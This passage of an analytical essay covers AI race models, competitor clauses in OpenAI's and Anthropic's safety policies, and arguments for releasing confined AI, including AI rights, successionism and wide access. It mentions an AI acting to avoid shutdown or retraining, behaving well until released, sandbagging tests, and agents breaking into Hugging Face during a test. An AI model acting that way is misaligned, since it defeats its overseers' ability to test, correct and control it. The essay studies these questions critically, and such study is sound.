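Governments can think the same way about each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. According to the same work, racing will probably encourage secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder. Teams in the 2013 model are safer when they don't know their rivals' capabilities, but Armstrong and colleagues noted that the secrecy this requires can also prevent the trust on which an agreement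 would depend.

Sharing the winner's gains could lower enmity between developers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) connects the race model with a proposal that developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits they later make. A developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to take risks to prevent it.

### What later models change

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that competitors who discover they are close together may take more risks, while those who discover they are far apart may take fewer, since the one behind has little hope of catching up and the leader has time to be careful. They also found that races tend to be more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Publishing test results could therefore make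 a race safer when there is a clear leader and more dangerous when it is close.

Better safety technology may also help less than expected. In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe analysed how rival states respond when a risky technology becomes safer. The improvement makes any given pace of development less dangerous, but it also makes a faster pace more attractive. If a new technique cuts the risk of an accident from 10% to 5% at the current pace, but both sides then speed up until the risk is 12%, everyone is less safe than before. More secure confinement could likewise encourage developers to build an AI they would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

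*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result about safety research. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to full speed. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability has risen above a safety threshold, which rises as research advances. Two equally capable firms both pause when they are only slightly above the threshold but race when they are far above it, presumably because waiting for research to catch up would take too long. Faster safety progress and more patience about future rewards both make pausing more likely. But even if safety research advances almost as fast as development can, there is still an equilibrium in which both firms race. If the model is right, developers are most willing to pause early on, when outsiders may see the least reason to.

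The models also differ in who they assume suffers from carelessness. In the 2013 model, every team loses everything in a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds in which participants who skip safety procedures move faster but bear the risk of disaster themselves. Real dangers fall between these cases. A developer whose chatbot leaks customers' data suffers a large part of the harm, while a loss of control over a powerful AI would hurt everybody, including careful developers.

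People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by being careless whatever the other does, though both would do better if both were careful. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that it need not be one. Customers, courts and regulators already give companies reasons to make safe products, and a developer may prefer to be careful provided that the others are too, in which case it needs to be sure that they will be.

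Two experiments from 2026 show how the same race can be either kind of problem. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compared people with language models as players, gives the rules. In each round a company either develops safely, advancing one step and paying a cost, or unsafely, advancing one and a half steps and adding to its risk of a setback. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later one. The company in front wins a prize unless a setback occurs, and companies that are level divide it. For a closely related race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculated what a company can expect from two simple strategies, where p is the chance of a setback for a winner that was unsafe in every round:

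| Company's strategy | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

If p is 30%, being unsafe earns about 85 against a safe rival and 48 against an unsafe one, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both companies end up with 48 when they could have had 59 by being safe. If p is 60%, being unsafe earns only 49 against a safe rival, so a company that trusts its rival to be safe does better to be safe too and earn 59. Against an unsafe rival, it still does better to be unsafe, earning 27 instead of 5.4. It is therefore stable for both companies to be safe or for both to be unsafe. This holds for any p from about 51.5% to 92.1%. Above that, being safe is the better choice whatever the rival does.

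Askell and her colleagues named five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust, a shared benefit if everyone cooperates, a shared loss if nobody does, low exposure and low advantage. The last two correspond to numbers in the table. Low exposure means losing little by being careful when the other side isn't, but here a careful company falls from 59 to 5.4. Low advantage means gaining little by cheating on a careful rival. If p is 60%, convincing evidence about the rival's behaviour would be enough to keep both companies careful. If p is 30%, they would also need penalties or some other change in the payoffs, such as an enforceable agreement to slow down together.

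The experiment also found that falling behind drives unsafe development. That fits the 2013 model, in which a team that knows it is weak chooses less safety. The finding suggests watching the companies in second and third place as well as the leader.

### Shorter safety testing at OpenAI

The models show why a developer might cut corners, but they are not evidence that any has. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new AI models for danger. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and described the tests as less thorough than before. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one of them called the change "reckless". A former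 technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that its developers later change.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its work on safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

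Eight sources make it likely that testing time shrank, but the reason is harder to establish. The reports attribute the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. However, automated tests would save time even without a rival, and a small update may need less testing than a new kind of model. Neither automation nor smaller updates explains the complaint that the tests had become less thorough. The reports suggest that the people who approved OpenAI's releases had less evidence to go on, but do not show that OpenAI released a dangerous model.

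### A clause for when rivals are careless

Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a new version of the company's safety framework, its published policy on the safeguards that each dangerous ability requires. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." A term that lets a developer relax its safeguards because of what rivals do is a competitor clause. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism.

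OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for weakening safeguards in response to a rival's release. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

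There is a reasonable case for the clause. If a rival's model already gives anybody instructions for a dangerous chemical, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same request, and its refusals may inconvenience honest chemists. The case is much weaker for an AI that might do harm on its own initiative, because a second uncontrolled AI adds its own danger to that of the first.

The requirement to stay above the rival also limits how far safeguards can fall. Two companies with this clause can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each has to remain more protective than the rival it cites. But a third company without such a rule could lead both to lower theirs. If careful developers kept their safeguards at 8 on a ten-point scale and a reckless one released a comparable model at 2, the clause would only require the careful ones to stay above 2. OpenAI would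 still have to show that the change added little risk, but each company could find this easy to show separately, since its own contribution would look small beside the danger the reckless one had already created.

The clause allows OpenAI to relax safeguards under certain conditions, but none of this proves that it has done so. Proof would be the public acknowledgement that OpenAI promised to make, or evidence that a particular protection became weaker after a rival's release. In August 2026, OpenAI was adding protection after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. A rival without the monitoring could do roughly a fifth more work on the same computers, so OpenAI was willing to accept a substantial disadvantage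 after a serious incident.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the original text made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened this exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. The promise therefore already depended on rivals' behavior well before Anthropic dropped it, though many people had taken it as binding and the company had not corrected them.

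Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed the promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It reasoned that total risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

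Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for dropping the promise. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to provide. A report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Rivalry is therefore only part of the explanation, and the dropped promise doesn't show how much of a difference it made.

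An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still respond to competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
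| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two promises apply only to AI models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-level research teams. Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, which is the most dangerous one in the race models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

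Anthropic changed its promises because it expected careless rivals to overtake it if it paused, but it acknowledged in February that this situation "has not yet arisen". It kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards in future, above all to security against theft by states, which became a recommendation to the industry. A company can also pause without having promised to. In November 2026 Anthropic held back new advanced models from general release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described it as under pressure from Wall Street's expectations at the time.

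Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research institute GovAI, saw several dangers in the change. A company that had promised to pause would attract public anger, and perhaps regulators, if it went ahead anyway. An actual pause would also have credibly signaled that the risks were serious and might have pushed others to act. A company that admits to unacceptable risk in a published report while defending the release is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They added that if collective action was the problem, Anthropic ought to press harder for regulation.

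Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old one. If it had kept the promise and then relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was false. The old thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would probably break, and they valued its new commitment to publish regular reports on risk.

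Their defence is persuasive about honesty but doesn't settle whether Anthropic's reasoning is right. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. The argument also depends on the rivals' speed being fixed. In the game with a p of 60%, a company may be careless only because it expects others to be, and a believable promise of caution from one of them could change its choice. In the game with a p of 30%, the promise would let the rival win the prize. Anthropic's position is strongest if the real race resembles the 30% game. The company has better information about that than most outsiders, but it also has more to gain from believing it.

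### Competing to be safer

Competition can spread precautions as well as remove them. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it can counteract a race to the bottom, which he considers very real. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also thinks customers and the press can have a similar influence.

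The spread of safety frameworks supports him to some extent. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed it. California, New York and the European Union later drew on such frameworks in their rules. But companies can also copy weaker commitments, which is why Williams and Freund feared that others would copy the removal of the promise to pause.

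Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that Anthropic therefore gives its rivals a reason to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Someone who thought those standards were nearly sufficient might accept it.

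The safety practices that rivals have copied most widely are also fairly easy to adopt. A company can publish a safety framework without slowing its research much, and can rewrite it later. Monitoring that takes 20% more computing would be a harder test of whether rivals will copy each other. Anthropic's policy commits it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard at similar cost, but the company has not promised to hold back a model until it succeeds.

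## Moral and political arguments for release

Some people, unlike a company that reluctantly releases an AI to keep up with its rivals, would release one because they think it is right, even if doing so hurts them. Some of them care about the AI's interests, some want to avoid a conflict between people and machines, some think machines should inherit the world, and some worry about which humans will control the machines. They don't all want the same kind of release, and some of their aims conflict.

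### Whether confinement wrongs the AI

Someone or something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a dog does and a chair doesn't. The philosopher David Gunkel asked whether machines could have it in *The Machine Question* (2012), which Sotala cites to show that not everybody would accept confining an AI. The argument for release runs like this:

1. Some AI has moral status, or soon will.
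2. It is wrong to lock up somebody with moral status who has done no harm.
3. Confining such an AI amounts to locking it up.
4. Its guards therefore ought to release it.

The first premise is uncertain because there is no accepted test for whether a computer program feels anything, and philosophers disagree about whether feeling is what matters. Some specialists whose opinions appear in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that having real goals or desires was enough. *AI Welfare*, MINT Research's review of recent work, reports estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 and a 50% chance that it will exist by 2050.

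The second premise is doubtful even for humans. Health officers quarantine travellers who may carry a deadly infection, although the travellers are innocent and most may be healthy. Most people accept this if the danger is serious, nothing milder would work, the confinement is as short as possible and the officers look after the people they hold. An AI whose goals nobody can check may also be both innocent and dangerous, so a guard could be certain of its moral status and still keep it confined.

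Confining an AI differs from quarantining travellers in several ways, most of which strengthen the case for release. Quarantine usually ends within weeks, because an infection would have shown itself by then. Nobody knows how long it takes to establish that an AI is trustworthy, so its confinement might never end. Unlike a health officer, a developer creates what it confines, and does so knowing that confinement will be necessary. It also earns money from the AI's work, which gives it a reason to keep the AI confined that a health officer doesn't have. Finally, a dangerous AI would do harm through its own decisions, unlike a traveller who infects people without choosing to. Confining an AI therefore resembles locking people up for crimes they might commit, which courts allow only in narrow circumstances.

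Continued confinement is easier to justify for an AI than for a quarantined traveller in one respect. The traveller's behaviour doesn't affect the result of a blood test, but an AI that wanted to get out could behave well until somebody released it.

So the comparison with quarantine doesn't justify holding an AI with moral status indefinitely and for profit. But the differences between the two cases mostly support outside review, a clear test for ending the confinement, or not building such an AI. They don't remove the danger of releasing one that already exists.

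A guard who is unsure whether an AI has moral status might think that doubt should count in favour of freedom, as it does in a criminal trial. But wrongly confining the AI and wrongly releasing it could both be grave mistakes. Let p be the chance that the AI has moral status and that confinement harms it, h the size of that harm, q the chance that release leads to disaster, and D the size of the disaster. If nothing else matters, release does less expected harm only when ph is greater than qD. With p at 20% and q at 1%, the harm of confinement would have to be more than a twentieth as bad as the disaster. Even if the guard were certain that confinement harmed the AI, that harm would have to be more than a hundredth as bad.

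These numbers are invented, and they don't settle every case. If the disaster would kill millions of people, keeping one AI in tolerable conditions seems unlikely to do a hundredth as much harm, though confining a billion copies that suffered might. Someone who thinks rights can't be traded against harms would reject the calculation altogether, though most such people still accept quarantine.

### Care without release

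Uncertainty about whether an AI has moral status is a much better reason to take modest precautions than to release it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argued that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will have moral status in the near future. It asked companies to develop ways of estimating that chance for particular systems and to prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. It recommended only modest steps that were compatible with safety work, and a company could follow all of them without lifting any of the limits on its AI systems.

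A duty of care governs how people treat an AI while they hold it. They might have a duty not to distress it for no reason, to save its weights instead of deleting them, or to give it a way to object. A duty to release would mean they must not hold it at all. Doctors on a quarantine ward have to treat their patients well, but they don't have to let them leave.

Concern for an AI's welfare can still conflict with safety. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that common safety practices would be ethically questionable if AI models had interests. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) explains that many safety tests deceive the model about its situation. *AI Welfare Risks* raises the same concern about restricting an AI's behaviour and about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some actions over others. A developer that gave up deceptive tests out of kindness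 would know less about whether its AI was safe, and might have to confine it for longer.

*Understand, align, cooperate* argues that we don't have to choose between protecting people and protecting AIs, because many of the best measures do both. For example, research into what an AI wants could help its developer treat it well and spot dangerous goals. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* adds that any states in an AI that work like welfare will affect its behaviour, whatever their moral importance, so safety researchers have their own reason to study them. That seems right, but it is a reason to pay attention to the AI's condition, which a guard can do without letting it out.

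Release might not help the AI. An ordinary product launch puts it to work for more customers. If the developer publishes the weights, strangers can run as many copies as they can afford and retrain or torment them, and nobody can stop them. An AI that was owed its freedom would need some control over its treatment, which neither kind of release provides.

*Futures with Digital Minds* includes the opinion that similar forces will produce dangerous abilities and the capacity for welfare at about the same time. If so, the moral case for freeing an AI will become stronger just as freeing it becomes more dangerous.

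### Rights as a way to avoid conflict

Another argument for giving AIs freedom doesn't depend on whether they feel anything. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AIs that are about as capable as humans and pursue goals their owners don't share. The owner of such an AI would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI could pursue its goals better by preventing that. They describe the situation with these payoffs:

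| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the riskier of the two races between developers. Both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each.

A law against deleting AIs could remove their reason to attack, but only if their work is valuable enough to humans. Suppose humans may still make an AI work for them, but the law requires them to treat it better, which moves 1,500 of their 5,000 payoff to the AI. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, while humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither side has a reason to change. If the original payoff were 3,999, no transfer would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer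 obedience, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, and it would attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would believe a promise of better treatment, since humans would gain by breaking it.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue from three premises: if AIs have no such rights, people and AIs each do best by striking first; trade makes both sides richer; and the two can trade on a large scale only if courts enforce their agreements. If all three are true, these rights give each side something to lose from a fight.

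In Salib and Goldstein's example, each round of honest trade earns each side 4 points. A surprise attack earns the attacker 10 and leaves the victim with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 2. Three rounds of trade earn each side 12, more than a surprise attack at the start. But mutual attack is stable too, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking as well. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights early would help show AIs that humans intend to trade.

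The example works because an attacker ends up with 10 points whenever it strikes. If it could keep the 8 points from two rounds of trade and then gain 10 by attacking, it would have 18, compared with 12 if it traded for a third round instead. So it matters a lot whether a war would destroy the gains from trade.

Peace also doesn't guarantee humans a good deal. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% and humans only 8%. Both sides would still gain from a settlement, but humans might have to accept little more than 8%.

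Their proposal would release an AI to a considerable degree, since an AI with customers and a bank account has to act in the world on its own behalf. They would still deny it any right to improve itself, copy itself or keep its activities private. They suggest regulators could require it to log how it used its computing power and hand over copies of its weights.

The obvious objection is that an AI with different goals will want to break some rule wherever the law draws the line. If an AI that owned a company could double its wealth by secretly starting an epidemic, its property rights wouldn't remove the temptation. Most people don't consider murder as a way to make money, because they have absorbed their society's norms, and courts can deal with the few who haven't. Courts might not cope with millions of agents that obeyed the law only when they expected to be caught breaking it. *AI and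 Consciousness* (2026) also warns that indiscriminate rights, such as a right to continued existence, could eventually endanger humanity.

A defender can reply that rights only have to make lawful trade worth more to the AI than the available crimes, and that an AI with property has something a court can take away. But this works only if courts and police can detect what a very capable AI is doing.

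Confinement also weakens the case for rights, because the first premise assumes that humans can't reliably control the AI. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would do little to reduce the danger from an AI that people could easily control in the long run. They would still rather grant rights too early than too late. They answer the worry that people could never take the rights back by arguing that a frightening attack would unite humans against the AIs. But an AI that slowly became rich might never alarm people enough to unite them, and many would come to depend on trading with it.

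### Advanced minds as successors

Some people think AI will and should take humanity's place, a view critics call successionism. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called future machines humanity's "mind children" and wrote in *Robot* (1999) that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". In 2023 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, announced a talk in which he urged people to "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI".

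A person with such views might also control an AI company. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalled an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, who co-founded Google with Sergey Brin. Page said that digital life was the desirable next step in evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Page and Brin have long held a majority of the shareholder votes at Google's parent company. Tegmark was reporting a private conversation from memory, though, and no known decision by Google followed from it.

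Sutton argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power. A case for release needs two more premises, that the successors would be worthy and that it is wrong to hold a worthy successor back.

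Even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to hurry. Intelligence doesn't guarantee a worthy successor. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a civilisation of advanced machines in which nobody was conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. A successionist therefore has good reason to examine an AI before letting it out. If its civilisation would last a million years, waiting a century would shorten that time by 0.01%. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a worthy successor by as little as 0.01 percentage points.

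Successionists can answer that people who profit from controlling an AI will never admit that it is worthy, so a temporary delay will become permanent. That is a fair worry and a reason to agree on a test in advance. But it doesn't give a guard permission to decide alone, because eight billion people would have to live with the result and hardly any of them have agreed to be replaced.

### Wide access and the concentration of power

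The political argument concerns people's access to AI, and its supporters needn't want any freedom for the AI itself. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The most capable AI will give great power to whoever can use it.
2. If a company or government keeps it for itself, other people will lose the means to check that power.
3. Wide access gives those means back.
4. Developers should therefore make their most capable AI widely available.

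Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, defends a moderate version of the argument in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), which gives his own opinions. He points out that AI agents working for a government wouldn't leak, blow the whistle or resign if it told them to pursue its opponents. Laws against surveillance were written when it took far more human work. He thinks that courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens will need strong AI models to keep watch on a government that has them.

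One of his scenarios begins with heavy job losses that people blame on AI. Public opinion turns against AI, data centre construction slows, and companies save their scarce computing power for the customers who pay most. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack, and the US government panics and bars all new models from general use. Only the laboratories and national-security agencies now have the best ones. China starts a secret programme, each side fears the other, and eventually one is tempted to strike first. He offers this as a rough outline of how things might go wrong, not as a forecast.

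The main objection is that wide access also spreads the means to do harm. If one in ten million users wants to start an epidemic, a service with a billion users has 100 users who want to. A small group that controls the only powerful AI might abuse it, but wide access lets the most malicious of a billion people try to abuse it too.

Barak accepts some restrictions, provided they address specific, measurable risks. He would have models refuse dangerous questions about biology, mainly to gain time for other defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. He expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. He also relies on monitoring, because the chance of being detected may deter a foreign spy who would otherwise risk only a refusal.

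He also responds to companies that use a model themselves but think it is too dangerous for the public. He argues that training the next model and serving national security are the riskiest uses of all, so a developer that trusts its safeguards for those uses should be able to build good enough ones for the public. He identifies a real inconsistency, but a company could also resolve it by keeping the model out of its own research.

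Some advocates go further and want developers to publish their models' weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that open models would ensure "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in 2023 that strict licensing of powerful models would concentrate power in whoever still had access to them.

Barak's argument doesn't extend to publishing the model's weights, because it relies on monitoring, and nobody can monitor what strangers do with their own copies. But if the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can still decide who uses it, and can cut off a newspaper or an opposition party. Publishing the weights takes away that control, but it doesn't spread power evenly, because a large model needs expensive chips and those who own the most chips can run the most copies. Giving courts,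 auditors and the press guaranteed access would address much of the political worry at a lower risk than either publishing the weights or letting the developer alone decide who has access.

Supporters of wide access may also oppose AI autonomy. Barak wouldn't want an AI to leak secrets even to stop an abuse of power, and he thinks AI should serve humanity, not lead it. He and a successionist could both vote to end a ban on public access, but for incompatible reasons.

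### People who acted on such beliefs

In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing the company's conversational model LaMDA for hateful language. Its replies included claims about its rights and a fear of being switched off, and he came to believe that it was a person. He told The Washington Post that he had reached this conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. After Google's managers rejected his evidence, he found a lawyer to represent LaMDA and in June 2022 published edited conversations with it. Google suspended him for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

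Scientists and philosophers generally disagreed with Lemoine, as *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* notes. LaMDA had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so it could produce moving sentences about fear whether or not it felt any. The case matters for confinement because somebody with inside access gave up his job for an AI that was weak by later standards. Lemoine wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. He is not known to have tried to copy it or give it more freedom. It also mattered that he couldn't make Google do as he asked and that his managers were unmoved.

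Later models can arouse similar feelings in people who make no such claims about them. A commenter on *Sympathy for the Model or Welfare Concerns as Takeover Risk* wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus had become so "mind-shaped" that he already preferred not to make it suffer. He added that this preference was more a fact about him than about the model.

Surveys suggest that a sizeable minority of Americans think some AI can already feel. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) combined three samples totaling 3,500 US adults. According to the Sentience Institute, which ran the surveys, 1,232 of them answered in November and December 2021 and the rest in 2023. About one in five of the 2023 respondents believed that some AI was already sentient. *AI and Consciousness* still gives a figure of about 20%, and adds that people attribute much less sentience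 to AI than to living things.

The number depends heavily on the question. In 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale from 1 to 100. Two thirds answered 2 or higher, which doesn't mean that two thirds thought ChatGPT was conscious. The choice of respondents matters too. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) ran the 2024 survey on both a nationally representative sample and people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The results differed substantially, although the Prolific group closely matched the census for age and sex.

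Support for AI rights is more common than belief that current AI can feel. In the 2023 survey, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, but people could do so while thinking that no such AI existed. Supporting legal rights also didn't necessarily mean supporting freedom, since a right not to be tortured is also a legal right. And 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, so most of the public seemed to want to avoid the moral problem by never creating such AI.

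AI researchers also take seriously the possibility that AI could have subjective experience. In May 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 of them and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that such AI would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. Some of those researchers may one day be in charge of a confined AI, so their opinions could matter more than the public's.

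Several US states have instead banned legal personhood for AI, according to MINT Research. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, before any AI had a serious claim to personhood.

### What developers have done about model welfare

Among the large developers, Anthropic has done the most publicly about model welfare. It announced a research programme on the subject in April 2025. That August it allowed two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models had welfare. In November it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company existed, and to interview models before retiring them. If a model later turned out to have had moral status, the company could use the saved weights to try to make amends.

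Other developers doubt that such measures are wise. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that research on model welfare was premature and dangerous because it would encourage people to believe that AI is conscious. He wanted companies to build AI that doesn't seem like a person. Guards would feel less sympathy for such an AI. But *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* warns that people may overlook the moral significance of an AI that isn't designed to look or act like a human.

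One of Anthropic's measures slightly extended a model's reach in response to its request. In its retirement interview, Claude Opus 3 asked to go on sharing its reflections, and in February 2026 the company gave the recently retired model a blog. Staff review each post before it appears. The permission to end conversations also gave models a new option. Neither change lifted a safeguard against serious harm, and Anthropic could reverse both at any time.

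The political argument has had more influence on decisions about access. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, including its largest model, on the day in July 2024 that Zuckerberg published his case for open models. He also gave business reasons, including that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system. Meta had tested the model and judged the risks acceptable, so it didn't think it was freeing a dangerous AI. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

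None of these developers is known to have lifted a safeguard because it thought an AI deserved freedom. That is only weak evidence that the motive has no influence, because an executive who acted partly out of sympathy could easily give a commercial reason instead. However, the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 treats Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain and says the company aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

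## Confidence that the AI is safe

People who think an AI is safe have little reason to resist pressure to release it. Sotala distinguishes confidence that the AI is too weak to do serious harm from confidence that it has no wish to, and the two require different evidence. Anthropic's plan to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases depends on someone judging correctly when to trust it.

People who believe their AI is safe may be right. In 2016 Sotala observed that AI researchers used no confinement and connected many of their systems directly to the internet, because they reasonably believed that those systems were nowhere near general intelligence. They were right, and confining a chess program, for example, would have achieved nothing. If an AI really is safe, releasing it is not a mistake, and confining it deprives people of its benefits. But guards can feel just as sure when they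 are wrong, so they need evidence that would look different if the AI were unsafe.

### Too weak to do harm, or unwilling to

Testers look for dangerous abilities by asking the AI to do things such as break into a practice network. They can do this without knowing its goals, provided it tries its best. But if it fails, they have learned only that they couldn't bring out the ability with the tools and time they had. Somebody else may later bring it out with better instructions or software. An AI would also look weak if it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. And a developer that trusts today's model because it is weak can't extend that trust to a stronger successor.

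Once an AI can do serious harm, its guards have to rely on its values or on the limits they keep on it. Its values are harder to test than the limits, because testers mostly see behaviour, and a hostile AI waiting for a chance to act would also behave well. Good values also offer no protection if a thief copies the AI's weights and retrains it.

Anthropic uses both kinds of confidence in its argument about misalignment. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also claims that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undiscovered, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several milder kinds. One claim could therefore be wrong without defeating the argument, if the others hold.

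However, the claims could fail together. A model with stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes might also be better at hiding its goals and getting past safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its argument, the possibility that covert abilities are stronger than it believes and that abilities and inclinations change suddenly as models grow.

### How much a good record proves

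Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a record of passed tests should change a guard's mind. Let d be the chance, before any tests, that the AI is dangerous, and r the chance that a dangerous AI would pass them all. If a safe AI always passes, the chance that the AI is dangerous after it has passed is

dr / (dr + 1 − d)

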